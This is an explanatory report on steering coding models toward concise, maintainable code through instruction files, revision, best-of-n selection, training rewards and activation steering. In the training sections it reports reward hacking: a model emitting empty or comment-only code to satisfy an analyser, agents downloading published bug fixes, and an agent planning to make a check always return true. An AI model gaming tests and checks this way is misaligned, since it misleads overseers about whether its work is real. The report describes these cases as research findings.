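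The files also need upkeep. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) lists studies that found security risks and common structural mistakes in them. An outdated instruction can be worse than none, because an agent that follows instructions closely will follow it too.

For the online shop, a useful file might be as short as this invented one:

```text
- Format prices with format_price().
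- Wrap all text that customers see in _().
- Use shop.http for web requests. It sets timeouts and limits retries.
- Don't copy patterns from legacy/. We are replacing it.
```

Each line records a fact or decision that isn't in public code. An agent could discover the first three by reading enough of the project, but it might not look. It would struggle to discover the fourth, because old code that a team wants to remove looks much like old code that it wants to keep. Adding "Write clean, maintainable code" would contribute nothing, and it might make the code slightly longer if Kadam's result carries over to agents.

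### Knowing every pattern but not which one fits

In October 2026, the engineer Cindy Sridharan described a more ambitious CLAUDE.md, created by having Claude read Sridharan's favourite programming books and blogs, the best open-source projects, and code by the engineers Sridharan respects most. Sridharan wrote that with "proper instructions, constraints, and context", Claude now almost always produced better code than Sridharan did.

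Calçado (2026), in *Every Trick in the Book*, disagrees with the many people who replied that the file was useless because the model had already learned everything in it. Models learned the notable books and patterns years ago, but the books give conflicting advice. A model can describe every documented way to connect a program to a database and still has to choose one for the application at hand.

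According to Calçado, models without guidance usually follow whatever pattern they find in the codebase, and otherwise write the simplest thing that works. Either habit can be right, but the existing pattern may be one the team has spent years trying to remove. The simplest code for fetching a web page may have no timeout and open a security hole, even though the team has already built a safe version in a module the agent never opened. Sometimes the model does the opposite and builds an elaborate design for needs that may never arise.

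On this view, Sridharan's file helps because of the choices it records, even if every sentence in it paraphrases something the model has read. This is plausible and fits Bohr's finding that two short samples made a set of rules more effective. But Sridharan's report is one expert's opinion of the results, and it doesn't compare them with what Claude produces from a short file or none. Sridharan also presumably gives clearer instructions and spots bad code faster than most people, so someone who copied the file might not get the same results.

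The nearest thing to a controlled test is Kadam's, in which one technique gave the model passages from style guides and examples of secure code. In a single call, this lowered the rate of maintainability issues by 2.85 per thousand lines on gpt-oss-120b. On Claude Opus 5.5 the reduction was 0.49, too small to distinguish from chance, and on both Gemma models the rate rose slightly. General good advice evidently does little for a strong model on small, self-contained tasks. The tasks had no existing codebase, however, so they couldn't test whether an instruction file helps a model choose what fits one.

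Calçado suggests drawing conventions from past code reviews, which are closer to the project than anyone's favourite books. In 2024, Calçado's team built a client a code-review system that could infer an organisation's conventions from its earlier pull requests, the reviewers' comments, and what engineers had accepted or rejected. Calçado now does something similar with a personal coding agent, but gives no measurements of how well either system works. Past reviews record which of many patterns a team chose, but they also include choices the team now regrets.

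## Steering by feedback, revision and selection

A programmer who dislikes a model's first attempt can ask for a revision, or for several attempts to choose from.

In January 2025, the data scientist Max Woolf asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a Python program that takes a million random whole numbers between 1 and 100,000 and finds the difference between the smallest and largest numbers whose digits add up to 30. Woolf then gave about the simplest feedback possible, replying "write better code" four times.

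The first answer was short and correct, and ran in 657 milliseconds. The first revision turned it into a class that calculated all the digit sums in advance, which made it 2.7 times as fast. The second split the work between several processes, but didn't run until Woolf fixed it. The third was longer and slightly slower. The fourth ran in about 6 milliseconds, roughly 100 times as fast as the original, and added what Claude called "enterprise-level features", including monitoring and a formatted table of results.

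Nobody had asked for speed or monitoring. For a reader, a better version of the original might have replaced its main loop with two lines:

```python
matches = [n for n in numbers if digit_sum(n) == 30]
return max(matches) - min(matches)
```

None of the revisions went in that direction. In a second trial, Woolf defined the goal as fast code with nothing unnecessary. Claude eventually reached about the same speed with far less code, but three revisions in a row added up hexadecimal digits instead of decimal ones, which gives wrong answers.

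Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, but the word "better" is still ambiguous. Any method of revising code must define improvement and check that the program still works.

### Five procedures

In **self-revision**, the model criticises its own work:

1. The model writes a program.
2. It lists the program's faults.
3. It rewrites the program to fix them.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it finds no more faults or runs out of calls.

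Using a **second model as reviewer** changes only step 2. The reviewer may be a different model or a fresh copy of the first. It gets the program and a list of criteria, but not the first model's conversation.

An **analyser loop** uses a tool's report instead of a model's opinion:

1. The model writes a program.
2. A static analyser lists its issues, and the agent's software passes a few of them to the model.
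3. The model revises the program.
4. The software runs the tests and the analyser again. It keeps the revision only if the tests pass and there are fewer issues.

A **refactoring pass** separates structure from behaviour:

1. The model finishes a working program, and the software saves a copy.
2. In a new request, the programmer asks for a better structure with the same behaviour.
3. The software checks that the two versions behave alike.
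4. The programmer keeps the new version only if it is an improvement.

**Best-of-n sampling** doesn't revise anything:

1. The model answers the same request n times.
2. The software discards programs that fail the available tests.
3. A ranking rule scores the rest, and the software keeps the top one.

The ranking rule limits what best-of-n can achieve. For the Django username bug, a rule that counts Pylint issues would reject a patch with an unused import. It probably wouldn't distinguish the two-line repair from the nine pasted lines, because Pylint would report no issues in either.

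### Why equal budgets matter

Suppose a model writes a good program 30% of the time, and a revision procedure that makes four calls to the model raises this to 60%. That looks like a great success. But the chance that four independent attempts include at least one good program is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

If the ranking rule can recognise the good program, trying four times is better than the revision procedure and takes the same number of calls. A study that compares the procedure only with a single attempt would not show this.

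Kadam found that few of the 628 studies in the review made comparisons at equal budgets. The studies reported that 76% of the techniques improved the quality they targeted, but only 70 studies measured any quality other than the target and correctness. Some of the apparent improvements also did not make the code better. In one user study, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied the security analyser CodeQL. In another study, GPT-4o repeatedly revised ten secure programs to improve them, and critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6% after five rounds.

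### Ten techniques on four models

Kadam then ran ten techniques on Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4. Three involve training, and the other seven are in the table below. Each technique was limited to 1, 4, 8 or 16 calls per task, including calls for criticism or review. Techniques that add an instruction, a plan or retrieved examples need only one call per program, so Kadam used their remaining calls for best-of-n. The experiments took 13.7 million requests and cost about $70,000.

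Best-of-n discarded programs that failed the examples in the prompt and ranked those with fewer analyser issues higher. Comparing issue counts would therefore unfairly favour it, so the main comparison used four other measures: cognitive complexity, an LLM judge's score, and two security benchmarks that test whether a program both works and resists attack. With four models, this gives 16 comparisons for each technique. The table shows the results with four calls and two scores for Opus 5.5.

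| Technique | Clearly better than best-of-4 | No clear difference | Clearly worse | Issues per 1,000 lines (Opus 5.5) | Judge's score out of 5 (Opus 5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality instruction | 0 | 7 | 9 | 20.0 | 4.42 |
| Plan first | 3 | 5 | 8 | 18.7 | 4.59 |
| Retrieved examples | 3 | 9 | 4 | 17.3 | 4.52 |
| Self-revision | 1 | 7 | 8 | 20.5 | 4.31 |
| Reviewer | 3 | 9 | 4 | 17.8 | 4.47 |
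| Analyser loop | 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.8 | 4.53 |
| Best-of-4 | – | – | – | 15.3 | 4.73 |
| Single call | – | – | – | 21.4 | 4.30 |

Best-of-4 matched or beat each of the first five techniques in 13 to 16 of 16 comparisons, though many of these were ties. It was clearly ahead of self-revision and the quality instruction, but about even with the reviewer, with four wins and three losses.

The differences may also be too small for most readers to notice. Kadam and a colleague rated a sample of the programs on a five-point scale. Every technique's average rating was within 0.19 points of best-of-4's, a difference smaller than the margin of error.

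Self-revision probably did badly because it adds no information. A model that missed a fault while writing a program may well miss it again when rereading. Kadam cites a survey which found that models correct themselves mainly when they have reliable external feedback. A person can provide that, as Andrej Karpathy did when he suggested a simpler design to an agent. Kadam didn't test human feedback, so the poor results for self-revision aren't evidence against it.

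### The analyser loop

The analyser loop reduced analyser issues by far the most. It removed 61–64% of the maintainability issues on every model, leaving about half as many as best-of-4 did.

Other measures didn't show the same improvement. The judge, Opus 5.5, scored the loop's code 0.17 to 0.54 points lower than best-of-4's on all four models. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also scored it lower on three of them. Opus 5.5 still rated the loop's code above a single call's on three of the four models, so the loop usually didn't make code worse than the first draft. But it used its calls on fixes that reduce the analyser's issue count more than they raise the judge's score. For example, Pylint reports functions without a description. Adding "Returns the average order" to `average_order` removes that issue without telling the reader anything new.

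The loop can also break working code. On HumanEval+, it lowered the share of correct programs from Gemma 4 31B by 9.9 percentage points compared with a single call. Each revision had to pass the example tests in the prompt, but the hidden tests were stricter. HumanEval+ is an old benchmark that the models may have memorised. The loss didn't appear on programming contests held after their training, where no technique made a clear difference to correctness.

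Kadam also tried the techniques on DeepSWE, a set of 113 larger tasks in real repositories, where each "call" was a complete run of an agent. This test measured only correctness, but covered 13 models. With 11 of them, the analyser loop scored lower than a single run, though usually by less than the margin of error. For Opus 5.5 the drop was clear, from 75.2% to 66.2%. Of the techniques, only the reviewer scored higher than a single run of Opus 5.5, at 76.6%, and that gain could easily be chance.

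As the number of samples grew, best-of-n chose programs with fewer issues, but on both Gemma models fewer of the chosen programs passed HumanEval+'s hidden tests. The ranking rule doesn't use those tests, so each extra candidate raises the chance that a tidy but wrong program ranks first.

### Sixty-six published techniques

In a separate experiment, Kadam compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. Most were either the most-cited techniques of their type or recent ones whose inventors reported the largest gains. Kadam ran each one as published, with up to 16 calls per task.

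Of the 66 techniques, 51 did better than a single call on the quality they were designed to improve, so most of the original claims had some basis. But only CodeChain, a form of self-revision guided by the program's structure, clearly beat best-of-n with about four calls. Twenty-two were clearly worse, and 43 showed no clear difference. With 66 comparisons, we would expect about two clear wins by chance alone, so even CodeChain's result isn't convincing.

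This comparison disadvantaged techniques that use few calls, since some use only one. Kadam therefore also ran best-of-n with two, three, five and eight calls, and compared each type of technique with the version closest to it in number of calls. Ignoring margins of error, 19 techniques then did better than best-of-n, up from 16. Some of the 43 unclear results could still reflect small benefits, because the margin of error on the main security test was about six percentage points.

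### How far to trust the comparison

Although the budgets were nominally equal, the techniques that revise code often stopped early and used on average only about 60% of their allowed calls. With a limit of four, they made about 2.4 calls, while best-of-4 made all four. Some of best-of-n's lead over self-revision may therefore come from making more calls. Kadam also matched calls rather than tokens, and a critique can be much shorter or longer than a program.

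In the study, Claude Opus 5.5 helped select the papers and extract their results, wrote some of the code, reviewed its own code, and acted as the main judge. A judge that favours its own style could raise Opus 5.5's scores relative to other models, but this bias should matter less when comparing two techniques on the same model. The second judge, from a different company, reached similar conclusions.

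Kadam is the sole author, and a colleague checked the selection of papers. Another team might have built the techniques differently, though 48 of the 52 published techniques that Kadam could check came within 5% of a result their inventors reported.

Most tasks were small Python programs. The maintainability scores also included programs that didn't work, so a technique that produces more short, broken programs may look better than it is.

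The study is good evidence that a team should try several samples before it builds an elaborate revision system. It is weaker evidence about agents in large projects, where a reviewer may spot an existing function that none of the samples used.

### Refactoring the same code five times

Anyone using a model to refactor code must decide when to stop. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 refactor 230 Java files five times in a row. The files came from a teaching collection of algorithms and already followed good practice. Each round used the same prompt, "Refactor this code for improved readability", and the model saw only the latest version.

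Most of the changes came early. The first round left 45% of lines unchanged, the second 76% and the fifth 92%. By the end, the average file had grown from about 56 lines of code to 73 and from 3.1 methods to about 6, and comments inside the code had almost disappeared.

The files therefore became 30% longer while their methods became shorter, a style that Robert Martin recommends and John Ousterhout criticises. Peitek and colleagues didn't measure whether people found the results more readable. Removing comments could help if they only repeated the code, but it could also delete the explanation for an odd-looking line.

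The researchers also started from two altered versions of each file, one with meaningless names and one without comments. These ended up with about the same number of lines and methods as the originals, so GPT-5.1 seems to apply the same style to whatever code it receives. But it didn't converge on a single best program. The files with and without comments began with identical code, but their similarity score fell from 0.98 to about 0.87 over the five rounds.

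The wording of the prompt affected whether the code stabilized. When told to pay particular attention to names, GPT-5.1 kept renaming things, sometimes back to an earlier name, and renaming still affected about a fifth of the lines in late rounds. Limiting revision to one or two rounds would avoid most of this and keep the changes small enough for someone to review.

### Does the code still do the same thing?

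Peitek and colleagues had usable tests for 154 of the files. The share of tests passed fell by less than one percentage point per round. The failures were usually in special cases such as empty input.

*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) reports far more damage. The researchers asked six models to simplify Python programs or make them faster. They then used differential fuzzing, running the old and new versions of each program on the same 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and comparing the results. The share of refactorings that changed the program's behaviour ranged from 18.6% for GPT-4o to about 35% for the worst model. Requests to simplify were no safer overall than requests for speed.

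In the shop's `average_order` function, for example, shortening `len(totals) == 0` to `not totals` would change what happens when `totals` is `None`. Tests with ordinary orders and with an empty list would still pass, but fuzzing would reveal the difference if its inputs included `None`.

The existing tests missed about a fifth of the changes in behaviour. Dristi and Dwyer excluded programs that timed out or didn't compile. Of the 3,538 refactorings they analysed, 202 (5.7%) passed every test but behaved differently.

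The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Peitek and colleagues counted individual tests, so a file that mishandles one special case may fail only one test out of many. Dristi and Dwyer counted the whole program as changed if its result differed for a single input, and their models were mostly older and weaker than GPT-5.1. Borg, Tornhill and colleagues also found that Claude Code broke few programs, but they checked with tests, which would have missed some changes.

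Even if each refactoring has only a 2% chance of changing behaviour unnoticed, 50 of them have a 64% chance of including at least one such change. Differential fuzzing is a good safeguard because the old program provides the right answers, so nobody has to write tests. It used to take a lot of manual setup, but *DIFUZZI* (2026) describes a tool that automates this. Fuzzing still covers only the inputs it tries, whereas a proof that the two versions are equivalent would cover every possible input.

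### Choosing the version that compresses best

Refactoring can also be combined with selection. Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, built a system called Librarian that moves logic shared by several programs into a library:

1. A language model describes what each program does, and the software groups programs with similar descriptions.
2. The model looks for functions already in the library that a small group of programs could use.
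3. It proposes eight ways to rewrite the group, each with any new library functions it needs.
4. The software discards rewrites that pass fewer tests than the original programs.
5. It keeps the rewrite with the shortest description length and adds the new functions to the library.

Librarian measures description length in surprise instead of lines:

description length = −log p(library) − the sum of log p(program | library) over all programs

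A small language model supplies the probabilities. Once the model has processed a function in the library, calls to that function are easy to predict and add little to the total description length. This measure also rewards golfing less than a count of lines or symbols does, because golfed code is hard to predict.

On ten collections of 30 contest solutions, Librarian reduced the description length to 53% of the original and the number of tokens to 66%. The code also became more predictable, with roughly a fifth less surprise per token. The share of tests passed rose by 6.3 percentage points to 90.7%, probably in part because the filter rejects rewrites that lower the pass rate and keeps those that happen to raise it.

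Kovačič and colleagues also tried choosing rewrites by token count or cyclomatic complexity, but only choosing by description length reduced all three measures. In a small test, four of the paper's authors compared 19 pairs of refactorings without knowing how they had scored. Description length agreed best with their preferences, although token count was a reasonable substitute.

The measure doesn't guarantee good abstractions. Library functions averaged about five calls each, but 38% had only one use in their collection, a form of bloat that programmers complain about.

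Coding agents did worse than Librarian at the same job. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet increased the description length of the contest solutions by 7%, and its code passed fewer tests than Librarian's. With Claude Sonnet 4, it reduced the description length by 23%. The budgets weren't equal, so Librarian's advantage may come partly from its eight attempts at each group.

The agents also tried to combine whole repositories, without Librarian's selection step. Description length rose in all 12 collections for which Kovačič and colleagues list results, by 20–80% for large repositories and much more for small ones. In one kind of failure, Claude Code wrote a shared library, imported it in the right place, and then duplicated its code instead of calling it. These agents date from the first half of 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

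Ordinary best-of-n sampling could also rank candidates by description length. This would penalise a candidate that repeats logic from elsewhere in the project, which is often not reflected in a count of analyser issues. Kadam found no peer-reviewed method that selects among candidate programs for readability or maintainability, so it is unclear how much a better ranking rule would help.

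## Steering by training

Training, unlike prompts, revision and selection, can change the code a model writes by default. It may also be why that code is bloated. One popular explanation is that developers reward models for passing tests and little else.

### Do rewards cause bloat?

The argument has four premises:

1. Training rewards programs that pass tests, and a clear program earns no more than a cluttered one.
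2. An unnecessary check rarely makes a program fail a test, but a missing check sometimes does.
3. People and models who compare answers tend to prefer longer ones, so training on their preferences makes answers longer.
4. A training task ends when the tests have run, so the model never has to maintain what it wrote.

Suppose a model checks for missing values in half of its attempts at some task. The attempts with the check pass 52% of the time and the others 50%. If the reward doesn't penalize length, it averages 0.52 with the check and 0.50 without it, so training slowly makes the check more probable. The check helps about one program in 50 and makes the other 49 longer without benefit.

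The reliance on tests is well documented in published research. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes several systems that learn to fix bugs in repositories mainly from test results, and it recommends using tests as the main reward wherever they exist.

The claim that extra checks carry almost no penalty is mostly an inference. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small faults in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair. One function needed a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including unrequested input validation. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair. Among the 530 most excessive working repairs from five leading models, 64.2% added broad checks or fallbacks.

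We would expect this if checks carried no penalty, but another result from the same study suggests otherwise. When prompted to keep as much of the original code as possible, models made smaller edits and their pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. Unnecessary changes therefore seem to have caused a few failures, so a test-based reward should discourage such changes.

Researchers have measured the preference for length in general answers, not in code. Kadam cites a study in which a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement from reinforcement learning from human feedback. Another study found a bias towards length in GRPO, a common training method that compares several attempts at a task and makes the better ones more probable. The original version averages the penalty for a wrong answer over its tokens, so the longer the answer, the weaker the penalty on each token.

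A long answer may contain a lot of reasoning and very little code. As of October 2026, Kadam knew of no study that had directly measured whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code. The nearest evidence is mixed. Zhu, Lim and Kan found that, with an ordinary prompt, turning reasoning on slightly reduced unnecessary edits for most of the models they compared, but GPT-5.5 added much more complexity with reasoning on.

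It is also uncertain whether longer training tasks would help. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents sequences of three changes to make to real Python projects. The agents attempted each later change twice, starting once from the developers' earlier work and once from their own. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own work, but the gap disappeared when that work passed all the earlier tests and hadn't already solved the next task.

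On this evidence, training a model by having it build on its own code would mainly teach it not to break things. It might not learn to be concise, because the next agent can work with cluttered code as long as the code works. But the study followed only three changes, and the typical developer's patch changed only 17 lines, so clutter could still cause problems that take longer to appear.

### Public code and missing context

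Models may instead have learned bloat from the public code in their pretraining data. If so, cleaner data should help, and it does a little. Kadam tested a technique that fine-tunes a model on code with common smells removed, and it raised Gemma 4 31B's average Pylint score from 6.83 to 7.21 out of 10. But fine-tuning comes after pretraining, so this doesn't show how a model would write if it had never been trained on bad code.

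Public code is unlikely to fully explain why models write verbose code. In SlopCodeBench, the average human repository was less than half as verbose as the agents' programs. Claude Opus 4.7 also wrote 40% less Java than Opus 4.6 for the same tasks. Public code probably didn't change that much between the two models, so the developer's choices must matter.

Missing context explains some bloat better than rewards do. In an experiment Kadam describes, GPT-3.5, working without code from the surrounding project, reused none of the project's functions and wrote redundant new ones. A model that can't see where a function's input comes from also has some reason to check that input. But on another benchmark, models that received relevant functions sometimes copied them and made their programs too complicated.

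Missing context wasn't the main obstacle in Zhu, Lim and Kan's tests either. Asking the models to preserve the original code reduced unnecessary editing by about a third, even though the request added no information about the project. This shows that the models were able to make smaller repairs but didn't do so by default.

These explanations are compatible. Missing context accounts well for duplicate functions, and public code accounts well for outdated habits. Rewards can explain why training doesn't remove either problem, and perhaps why it leads models to add needless checks. The best way to test the effect of rewards is to train copies of the same model with different ones, which researchers have done with small models.

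### The policy that learned to write nothing

Developers can use preference pairs to train a model to write better code. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a developer collects two answers to each request and trains the model to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. To encourage short code, the developer could pair two programs that both pass the tests and mark the shorter one as preferred.

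In the thesis *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Sivapiran (2026) tried DPO and a related method on five open models and their instruction-tuned versions. Training on preferences about quality improved the quality scores by 10.6% on average, while training on preferences about correctness improved the correctness scores by 4.9%. The quality scores covered readability, style and how well the model explained its code, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean less bloated code.

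The reward can also come from an analyser's report. *Towards Trustworthy AI Software Development Assistance* (2023) proposed this and assumed that the aims of code quality would mostly not conflict. *FALCON* (2024) based its reward on test results and a language model's scores for style and complexity.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, found that tests must remain part of the reward. In an early experiment, they rewarded a model only for code in which their analyser found no faults. The model learned to produce empty code or only comments, which gave the analyser nothing to report.

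They then combined the two signals:

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

Quality is 1 if the analyser finds no faults and 0 if it finds any. A program that doesn't run gets −1. When quality and correctness are weighted equally, only a program that is both clean and correct scores 1. A function that always returns 0 can still score about 0.5 if its type annotations are correct, and a function that passes every test but lacks one type annotation also scores 0.5.

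The table shows the results for two small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 and 3 billion weights, on programming problems.

| Model | Reward | Passed tests | No faults found | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | No extra training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| | Tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| | Quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| | Combined | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 3B | No extra training | 49.9% | 14.1% | 9.8% |
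| | Tests only | 56.1% | 14.6% | 11.4% |
| | Quality only | 46.6% | 93.8% | 44.3% |
| | Combined | 55.5% | 92.7% | 52.4% |

The quality-only reward ruined the smaller model but did much less damage to the larger one, so it doesn't always cause collapse. The tests-only reward barely changed the 3B model's quality. But on a separate set of database tasks, it reduced the share of a 7B model's programs in which the analyser found no security faults from 88.2% to 5.9%. This is good evidence that training on tests alone can damage a quality the tests don't measure, although the quality here was security, not concision.

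The measure of maintainability was narrow. It relied on MyPy, which checks the types in Python code, so a bloated program with perfect type annotations would get full marks. Training and evaluation also used the same analyser.

Kadam retrained Gemma 4 31B with their method and scored its code with Pylint instead. A single call to the original model averaged 6.83 out of 10. Retraining raised the average to 7.59, about the same as sampling the original model three times and keeping the best result (7.58).

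Kadam also trained two Gemma models in three ways, all of which favoured programs that passed the tests and had few analyser issues. With best-of-4 sampling, the trained models produced 2.5 to 6.7 fewer analyser issues per thousand lines than the original models did with the same sampling. Cognitive complexity didn't clearly change, and average human ratings rose by at most 0.07 on a five-point scale, well within the margin of error.

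Tests stop the empty program from winning, but a model can exploit tests too. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's technical report on the model, describes agents that downloaded the published fix for a bug instead of working it out. The developers responded by creating training examples based on such cases, screening the tasks and running audits during training. Kadam cites another training run in which an agent planned to make a checking function always return true, which would earn the full reward but produce code that is worthless to maintain.

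### Rewarding small edits

A penalty for unnecessary changes is closer to what a reviewer wants. Zhu, Lim and Kan define excess editing as the share of tokens the model changed minus the share that the smallest repair changes. Three experienced programmers compared 100 pairs of working repairs. When a majority found one repair easier to review, it was the one with less excess editing in 94.8% of cases, a level of agreement with people that few automatic measures of code quality reach.

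The researchers used this measure in reinforcement learning:

reward for a working repair = 0.1 − excess editing

A failed repair gets −0.2. A working repair with an excess of 0.05 gets 0.05, but one with an excess of 0.35 gets −0.25, less than a failed repair.

They compared several ways of training Qwen3-4B, a small open model. These results are for kinds of bug that weren't in the training data:

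| Training | Bugs fixed | Excess editing | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying minimal repairs | 45.8% | −0.008 | 0.006 |
| DPO, preferring smaller edits | 78.7% | 0.092 | 0.348 |
| Reinforcement learning, tests only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Reinforcement learning, tests and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence that the reward affects bloat, because only the reward differs. The model trained with the penalty did about a quarter as much excess editing and fixed slightly more bugs. This shows that a different reward can make edits smaller, but it doesn't prove that test-based rewards made commercial models write bloated code.

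The model trained to copy minimal repairs fixed 93.2% of bugs of the kinds it had trained on but fewer than half of the unfamiliar ones, and its score on a general programming benchmark fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. Reinforcement learning with the edit penalty left the general score almost unchanged at 33.2%. Training a small set of added weights worked almost as well as training the whole model, which suggests that learning to make small edits mostly changes how the model tends to edit rather than teaching it a new skill.

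The trained model also made smaller edits when repairing real Java bugs, changing 35.3 tokens per repair instead of 51.9, though both versions fixed only about 7% of the bugs.

Adding more measures to the reward doesn't necessarily help. When Zhu, Lim and Kan added a penalty for cognitive complexity, the repairs became more complex, with an average added complexity of 0.769. They think the measure is too coarse for small repairs.

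*CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) studied larger changes in Rust projects and found that taste accounts for some of the unnecessary editing. Four open models generally made smaller changes to their own code than to other models' code, although the difference was statistically significant in only seven of the 16 comparisons. One of the models, Olmo3 7B, renamed a variable from `tmp_dir` to `td` while making an unrelated change. Asking for the smallest possible edit consistently helped the models in Zhu, Lim and Kan's tests, but it didn't consistently help these four.

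Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B with a reward that multiplies a score for small edits by a score for whether the code builds and passes tests, so a small edit that doesn't work gets a low reward. Training halved the size of the model's edits. The model also passed more tests on code by every other author, but not on code it had written itself.

Other systems use different safeguards against changing too little code. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) applies the penalty only when enough of the model's attempts at a task are correct. *BoostAPR* (2026) caps the penalty. *AiXapply* (2026), which trains a model to merge a given change into a file, deducts 0.25 for each error inside the intended region and 0.35 for each side effect outside it.

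An edit penalty suits bug fixes but could discourage refactoring. For the Django username bug, it would rightly favour the two-line repair over the nine pasted lines, but it would also favour leaving the pattern in two places over storing it once. An agent that always made the smallest change might keep adding branches to an already long `main` function, so a team would still need other rewards for reorganising code.

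### Judges, rubrics and longer tasks

A language model can judge qualities that are hard to express in a formula. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a reward that includes a model's quality score. To encourage responses with several edits, the developers tried adding a bonus for them if the quality score was at least 0.7. The average number of edits per response was slightly higher with the bonus (a median of 1.41 instead of 1.33), but the acceptance rate fell and fewer edits were valid. The results supported removing the bonus.

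*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a broader reward, which combines fixed rules, a model's evaluation and constraints on how the agent uses tools and does engineering work. The reward also gives partial credit for passing some of the tests. Partial credit helps a model learn from failed attempts, but it might encourage error masking, because a program that hides an error and carries on may pass more tests than one that stops.

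OpenAI's announcement of cleaner code style in GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't reveal whether the improvement came from a reward, better data or something else.

Maintainers' rubrics, like those in FrontierCode, could also supply a reward. They would be more specific than a general request to judge quality, but slow to produce. At FrontierCode's rate of 40 hours per task, one person would need about 90 years of full-time work to produce 4,141 tasks, the number Zhu, Lim and Kan used for training. Models could write rubrics faster, but someone would have to check that the rubrics matched what maintainers want.

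A developer could also train a model on tasks like those in SlopCodeBench, where it has to extend its own programs. Rewarding it only for passing later tests might not be enough, because erosion in SlopCodeBench barely predicted whether the next step would succeed. Longer programs did make the next step more expensive, so subtracting the cost of later work from the reward might teach concision, but the model could also learn to cut that cost by checking its work less.

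### Changing a model's activations

Researchers can also steer a model without retraining it, by changing the numbers that the network computes as it writes. These numbers are called activations. One method finds the typical difference between activations for two kinds of code, such as secure and insecure code, and adds a multiple of that difference:

new activations = old activations + strength × difference

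This requires access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed model can't do it. Kadam tested two such methods from 2026, SCS-Code and DuoSteer, both designed for security. On Gemma 4 31B, SCS-Code raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure from 47.9% to 54.5%, and DuoSteer raised it to 51.9%, while best-of-n with about four calls reached 57.1%. The Pylint scores were 6.85 with SCS-Code, 6.55 with DuoSteer and 6.83 without steering, so the more secure code wasn't noticeably tidier.

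Steering a model towards a style would require its activations to carry information about style, and they seem to. In *PreMaQ*, Wakamatsu, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict a program's quality from a model's activations before the model wrote the first token. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.57 with a Pylint-based score and 0.65 with the maintainability index.

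The predictor may do well partly by recognising which problems need long programs, because the maintainability index depends heavily on length. Even if certain activations correlate with clean code, adding them may not make the model write it.

### Do more capable models write better code by default?

More capable models seem to write cleaner code, so developers might be able to concentrate on capability and let quality follow. In Kadam's comparison of 13 current models, those that solved more new contest problems had fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines (correlation −0.96) and got higher marks from an LLM judge (correlation 0.90). On larger tasks, models that solved more of DeepSWE had less structural erosion in SlopCodeBench.

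However, a strong correlation can go with a small improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 solved more than three times as many contest problems as gpt-oss-120b (69.8% against 21.9%), but its code had only about a quarter fewer issues (21.4 per thousand lines against 29.2). The prompts in the maintainability tests also named the desired quality, so the results partly reflect how well a model follows instructions.

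Huang and colleagues profiled 73 models from 2025 and earlier and found that better correctness often came with structural trade-offs rather than simpler code. They compared the most accurate model from each of several organisations, and even these could differ widely in how many issues Pylint found. On hard problems, it found an average of 9.6 issues per program from OpenAI's o3 and 61.9 from OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, whose programs had only about a third more lines of code.

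In Wakamatsu and colleagues' study of four open models, the average share of tests passed rose with size, from 52.5% for a model with 6.7 billion weights to 82.0% for one with 27 billion. But among programs that passed, the average maintainability index fell from 78.2 to 66.2, and the Pylint-based score had no consistent trend.

This comparison is unfair to the largest model, because it solved harder problems that probably needed longer programs. On HumanEval+, where all four models did well, the largest had the best Pylint-based score. The models also came from different families, so size wasn't the only difference between them.

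Zhu, Lim and Kan found that unnecessary editing rose from 0.108 in the 14B Qwen2.5-Coder model to 0.127 in the 32B one, so it didn't fall steadily with size. Among leading models, GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort fixed 82.3% of the bugs, but its excess editing was more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7, which also had a high success rate.

More capable models therefore seem to make fewer of the mistakes that analysers and judges detect, but they don't reliably write less code. In Sonar's tests, for example, code length jumped between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.
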